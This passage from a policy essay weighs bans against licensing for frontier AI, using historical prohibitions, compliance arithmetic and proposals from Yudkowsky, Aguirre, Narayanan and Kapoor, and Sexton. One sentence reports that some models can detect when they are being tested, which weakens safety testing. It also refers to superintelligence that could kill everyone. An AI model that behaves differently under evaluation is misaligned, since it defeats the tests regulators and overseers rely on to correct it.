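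The last change would come when a company trains a dangerous model, because a few chips can then run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody can prove to a rival government that all of them have been deleted. Barnett rates this change, along with continued progress in training methods, as almost impossible to reverse.

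He does not say when the window will close, and he thinks governments may not recognize the point of no return until it has passed. He therefore wants them to start tracking chips now, even if they never impose a ban. His institute wants a ban, and someone could share his uncertainty about timing but not his urgency. Still, each mechanism is plausible on its own, and tracking chips costs far less than halting development. If he is right, the "hidden" row in the comparison will change from no to yes, and frontier AI will look more like encryption.

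### Why a ban might turn into licensing

The best argument that an AI ban would soften is that the potential gains are too large for governments to give up. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to replace most human labor could multiply economic output and bring overwhelming military advantage, which would give governments strong reasons to allow it. As training became cheaper, enforcing a ban would also require more and more surveillance. They think governments could police training runs beyond about 10²⁷ operations for some time, but that regulation is unlikely to delay the economic effects for decades.

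A close historical parallel is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Britain gave up the policy as futile. The ban lasted more than half a century, so the example is better evidence that bans on valuable technologies leak than that they end quickly.

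American politics gives a more immediate reason to expect licensing. When Congress allowed beer in 1933, brewers were ready to reopen. If Congress banned new frontier models, AI companies would be far richer than those brewers and would still be operating. If Congress later changed its mind, it could turn the government's existing review of models into a formal license. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took 18 days to move from an effective ban on two Anthropic models to conditional permission. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published that month by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the supposedly voluntary review a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

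An accident could push policy from licensing toward a ban. India banned online money games despite the tax revenue they generated, and Thailand restricted cannabis again after complaints about open sale. A serious AI disaster under a licensing system might lead to a ban with much stronger support than one passed as a precaution.

### When one violation is enough

Most of the earlier bans could do some good even when many people broke them. Americans drank roughly 40 percent less in the later 1920s than in 1915, and anyone who thought drinking harmful could count that as a partial success. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe may do no good if many people break it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the lives at stake, because everyone would still die, slightly later.

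A liquor ban that 98 percent of bars obeyed would have been a great success, but that rate of compliance could be too low for a ban on catastrophically dangerous AI. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers are able to build such a system, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of breaking the ban, independently of the others. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent, in a single year and about 64 percent over ten years.

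A violation need not end in catastrophe. If inspectors stopped half of the violations in time, the chance of one getting through would be about 5 percent a year and 40 percent over ten years. The same calculation applies to licensing, because an approved developer can make a mistake. If five licensed companies each had a 2 percent yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, the combined yearly chance would again be about 10 percent. The argument therefore supports strict rules and few developers, but favors a ban over licensing only if violations of the ban would be rarer than mistakes under the license.

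Whether a ban would last also depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would break the treaty if it understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too. On this view, demand for superintelligence would collapse, and a ban would have as little to prevent as the one on cloning people. But they concede that some country might be reckless enough to try building it if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

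Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, and that Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. He is still building frontier AI. Belief in a serious risk has not been enough to make the leading developers stop, partly because each expects the others to continue. For Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to work, governments would have to think disaster nearly certain or trust that their rivals have stopped too.

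### Prohibition, resilience and licensing

Supporters of prohibition often do not favor bans in general. Yudkowsky and Soares think the United States regulates medicines, housing and nuclear power far too heavily, and they find it absurd that every state licenses hair stylists. Yudkowsky would regulate a product according to how far its harm reaches. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, the state should usually leave them alone. If it harms bystanders, cities and countries can set their own rules. If it can kill people on the other side of the world, it needs a treaty. For AI, he wants states to enforce that treaty by force if necessary, including a conventional airstrike on a rogue data center if diplomacy fails, and to announce this clearly so that force is never needed.

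Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, would combine a ban with licensing. To prevent superintelligence, he proposes a worldwide cap on the computing used for any AI system, starting at 10²⁷ operations. Weaker systems would need licenses that became stricter as capability rose, and developers would face the heaviest legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. He accepts that some AI is safe enough to license, so lobbying would probably concentrate on which systems to ban and which to license.

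In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose limiting who may have powerful AI, including by requiring licenses to build or distribute it. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that criminals will ignore a license requirement. They also argue that restrictions would leave many services dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect many of them at once. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

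The 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favors resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents wherever they come from. It suggests using AI to find security holes in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. It argues that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. It admits that the federal government has a poor record of investing in resilience.

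Barnett's account suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right about the bottleneck. Training a frontier model depends on scarce hardware, but copying a finished model or publishing a better training method does not. Their case for resilience is strongest against people who misuse AI, because a defender can often block a cyberattack or refuse to sell dangerous materials. It is much less clear what resilience would mean against a system more capable than all its defenders. They say that limiting access would seem appealing, and possibly necessary, to someone who expects superintelligence. Their main disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about whether superintelligence is coming.

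Supporters of licensing want AI treated like other products that can hurt the public. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, points out that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before release. He wants mandatory testing of frontier models, with the power to block any that fail. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Amodei similarly compares AI with aircraft, which regulators test and can ground. Kaplan also wants officials to test and approve the more powerful systems, though he considers a ban on superintelligence unworkable because no test separates it from current AI.

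This approach works only if the tests are reliable. An aircraft inspector knows what a failing wing looks like, but developers do not fully understand why their models behave as they do, and some models can detect when they are being tested. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* argues on similar grounds that a treaty dismantling the supply of AI computing would be an easier way to make the risk acceptable than other forms of regulation. Glaeser and Shleifer made the same point about liquor shops, where an inspector could spot an open shop more easily than an unpaid tax. Stopping may be easier to check, but getting governments to agree to it is much harder. Congress could pass Sexton's plan without China's cooperation, which a treaty to dismantle the industry would need in order to work.

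### Design lessons from the earlier cases

An AI ban should state in law the condition for lifting it and who decides when that condition is met. The 2014 pause on funding for risky virus research had a condition but no deadline, and lasted 38 months. The suspension that began in 2025 had deadlines, but nothing happened when agencies missed them. The best precedent for such a condition is the test in which NIH fed altered bacteria to mice, because the result could have confirmed fears as easily as it eased them. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on superintelligence, so the evidence would have to come from weaker systems, and people would argue about how much it proved. A law meant to prevent catastrophe would need to keep the ban in force if officials missed a deadline, even though that gives opponents of AI a reason to delay.

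Exemptions need to limit the right thing. The hemp law allowed up to 0.3 percent THC by weight, which suited a crop but let manufacturers sell intoxicating drinks. A fixed compute limit has a similar flaw, because it allows more capable models each year. An exemption for medical AI could also go wrong if it covered general models sold to hospitals. One modeled on the exemption for CFC inhalers would cover hospitals and laboratories for specific tasks, not the companies that build general models. The largest exemption, for existing AI services, can't be narrow, and a ban seems unlikely to pass without it.

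Money from levies should go to a body other than the one that grants licenses. The 25 percent duty on Nvidia's H200 made it harder to tell whether officials believed the sales were dangerous. Sexton warns that private auditors paid by AI companies could end up approving those companies' work without real scrutiny. But revenue does not always keep a trade legal. Governments have banned trades that brought them a lot of money, including opium in the Straits Settlements and online money games in India. Governments that rely on levies could do as officials in the Straits Settlements did, putting part of their income into a reserve fund to replace the opium money.

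The licensing body still needs its own budget. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. Funding fixed for several years would keep Congress from blocking licenses by underfunding the agency, without making the agency depend on the companies it regulates.

Before banning frontier AI, a country has good reason to seek agreement from the other countries able to build it. State lottery bans weakened as neighboring states began selling tickets. The Montreal Protocol did better by bringing in the main producers, forbidding trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and paying poorer members to comply. Yudkowsky says he told the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centers that an AI abroad could kill Americans as easily as one at home. The sponsors later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

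A treaty may not have to come first, though. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and that did not prevent a treaty. An American pause on AI would gain only about six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate, so it would have to be part of a negotiation already under way. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, as Barnett points out, but those talks took years.

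Governments should write licensing rules before they need them. American states had a detailed plan for controlling alcohol two months before national Prohibition ended, and most had a working agency within two years. Thailand lifted its cannabis ban with no law ready, and the resulting disorder helped opponents close the market. Sexton complains that when the Commerce Department restored access to Anthropic's models in June, it did not explain what had made them safe.

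The license also has to survive a court challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs. A license with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would avoid the features that judges disliked in the Bernstein encryption case, and would be more likely to survive than the private letter Anthropic received. But a ready-made license also makes a ban easier to lift, so anyone who wants a permanent ban has a reason not to help write the license.
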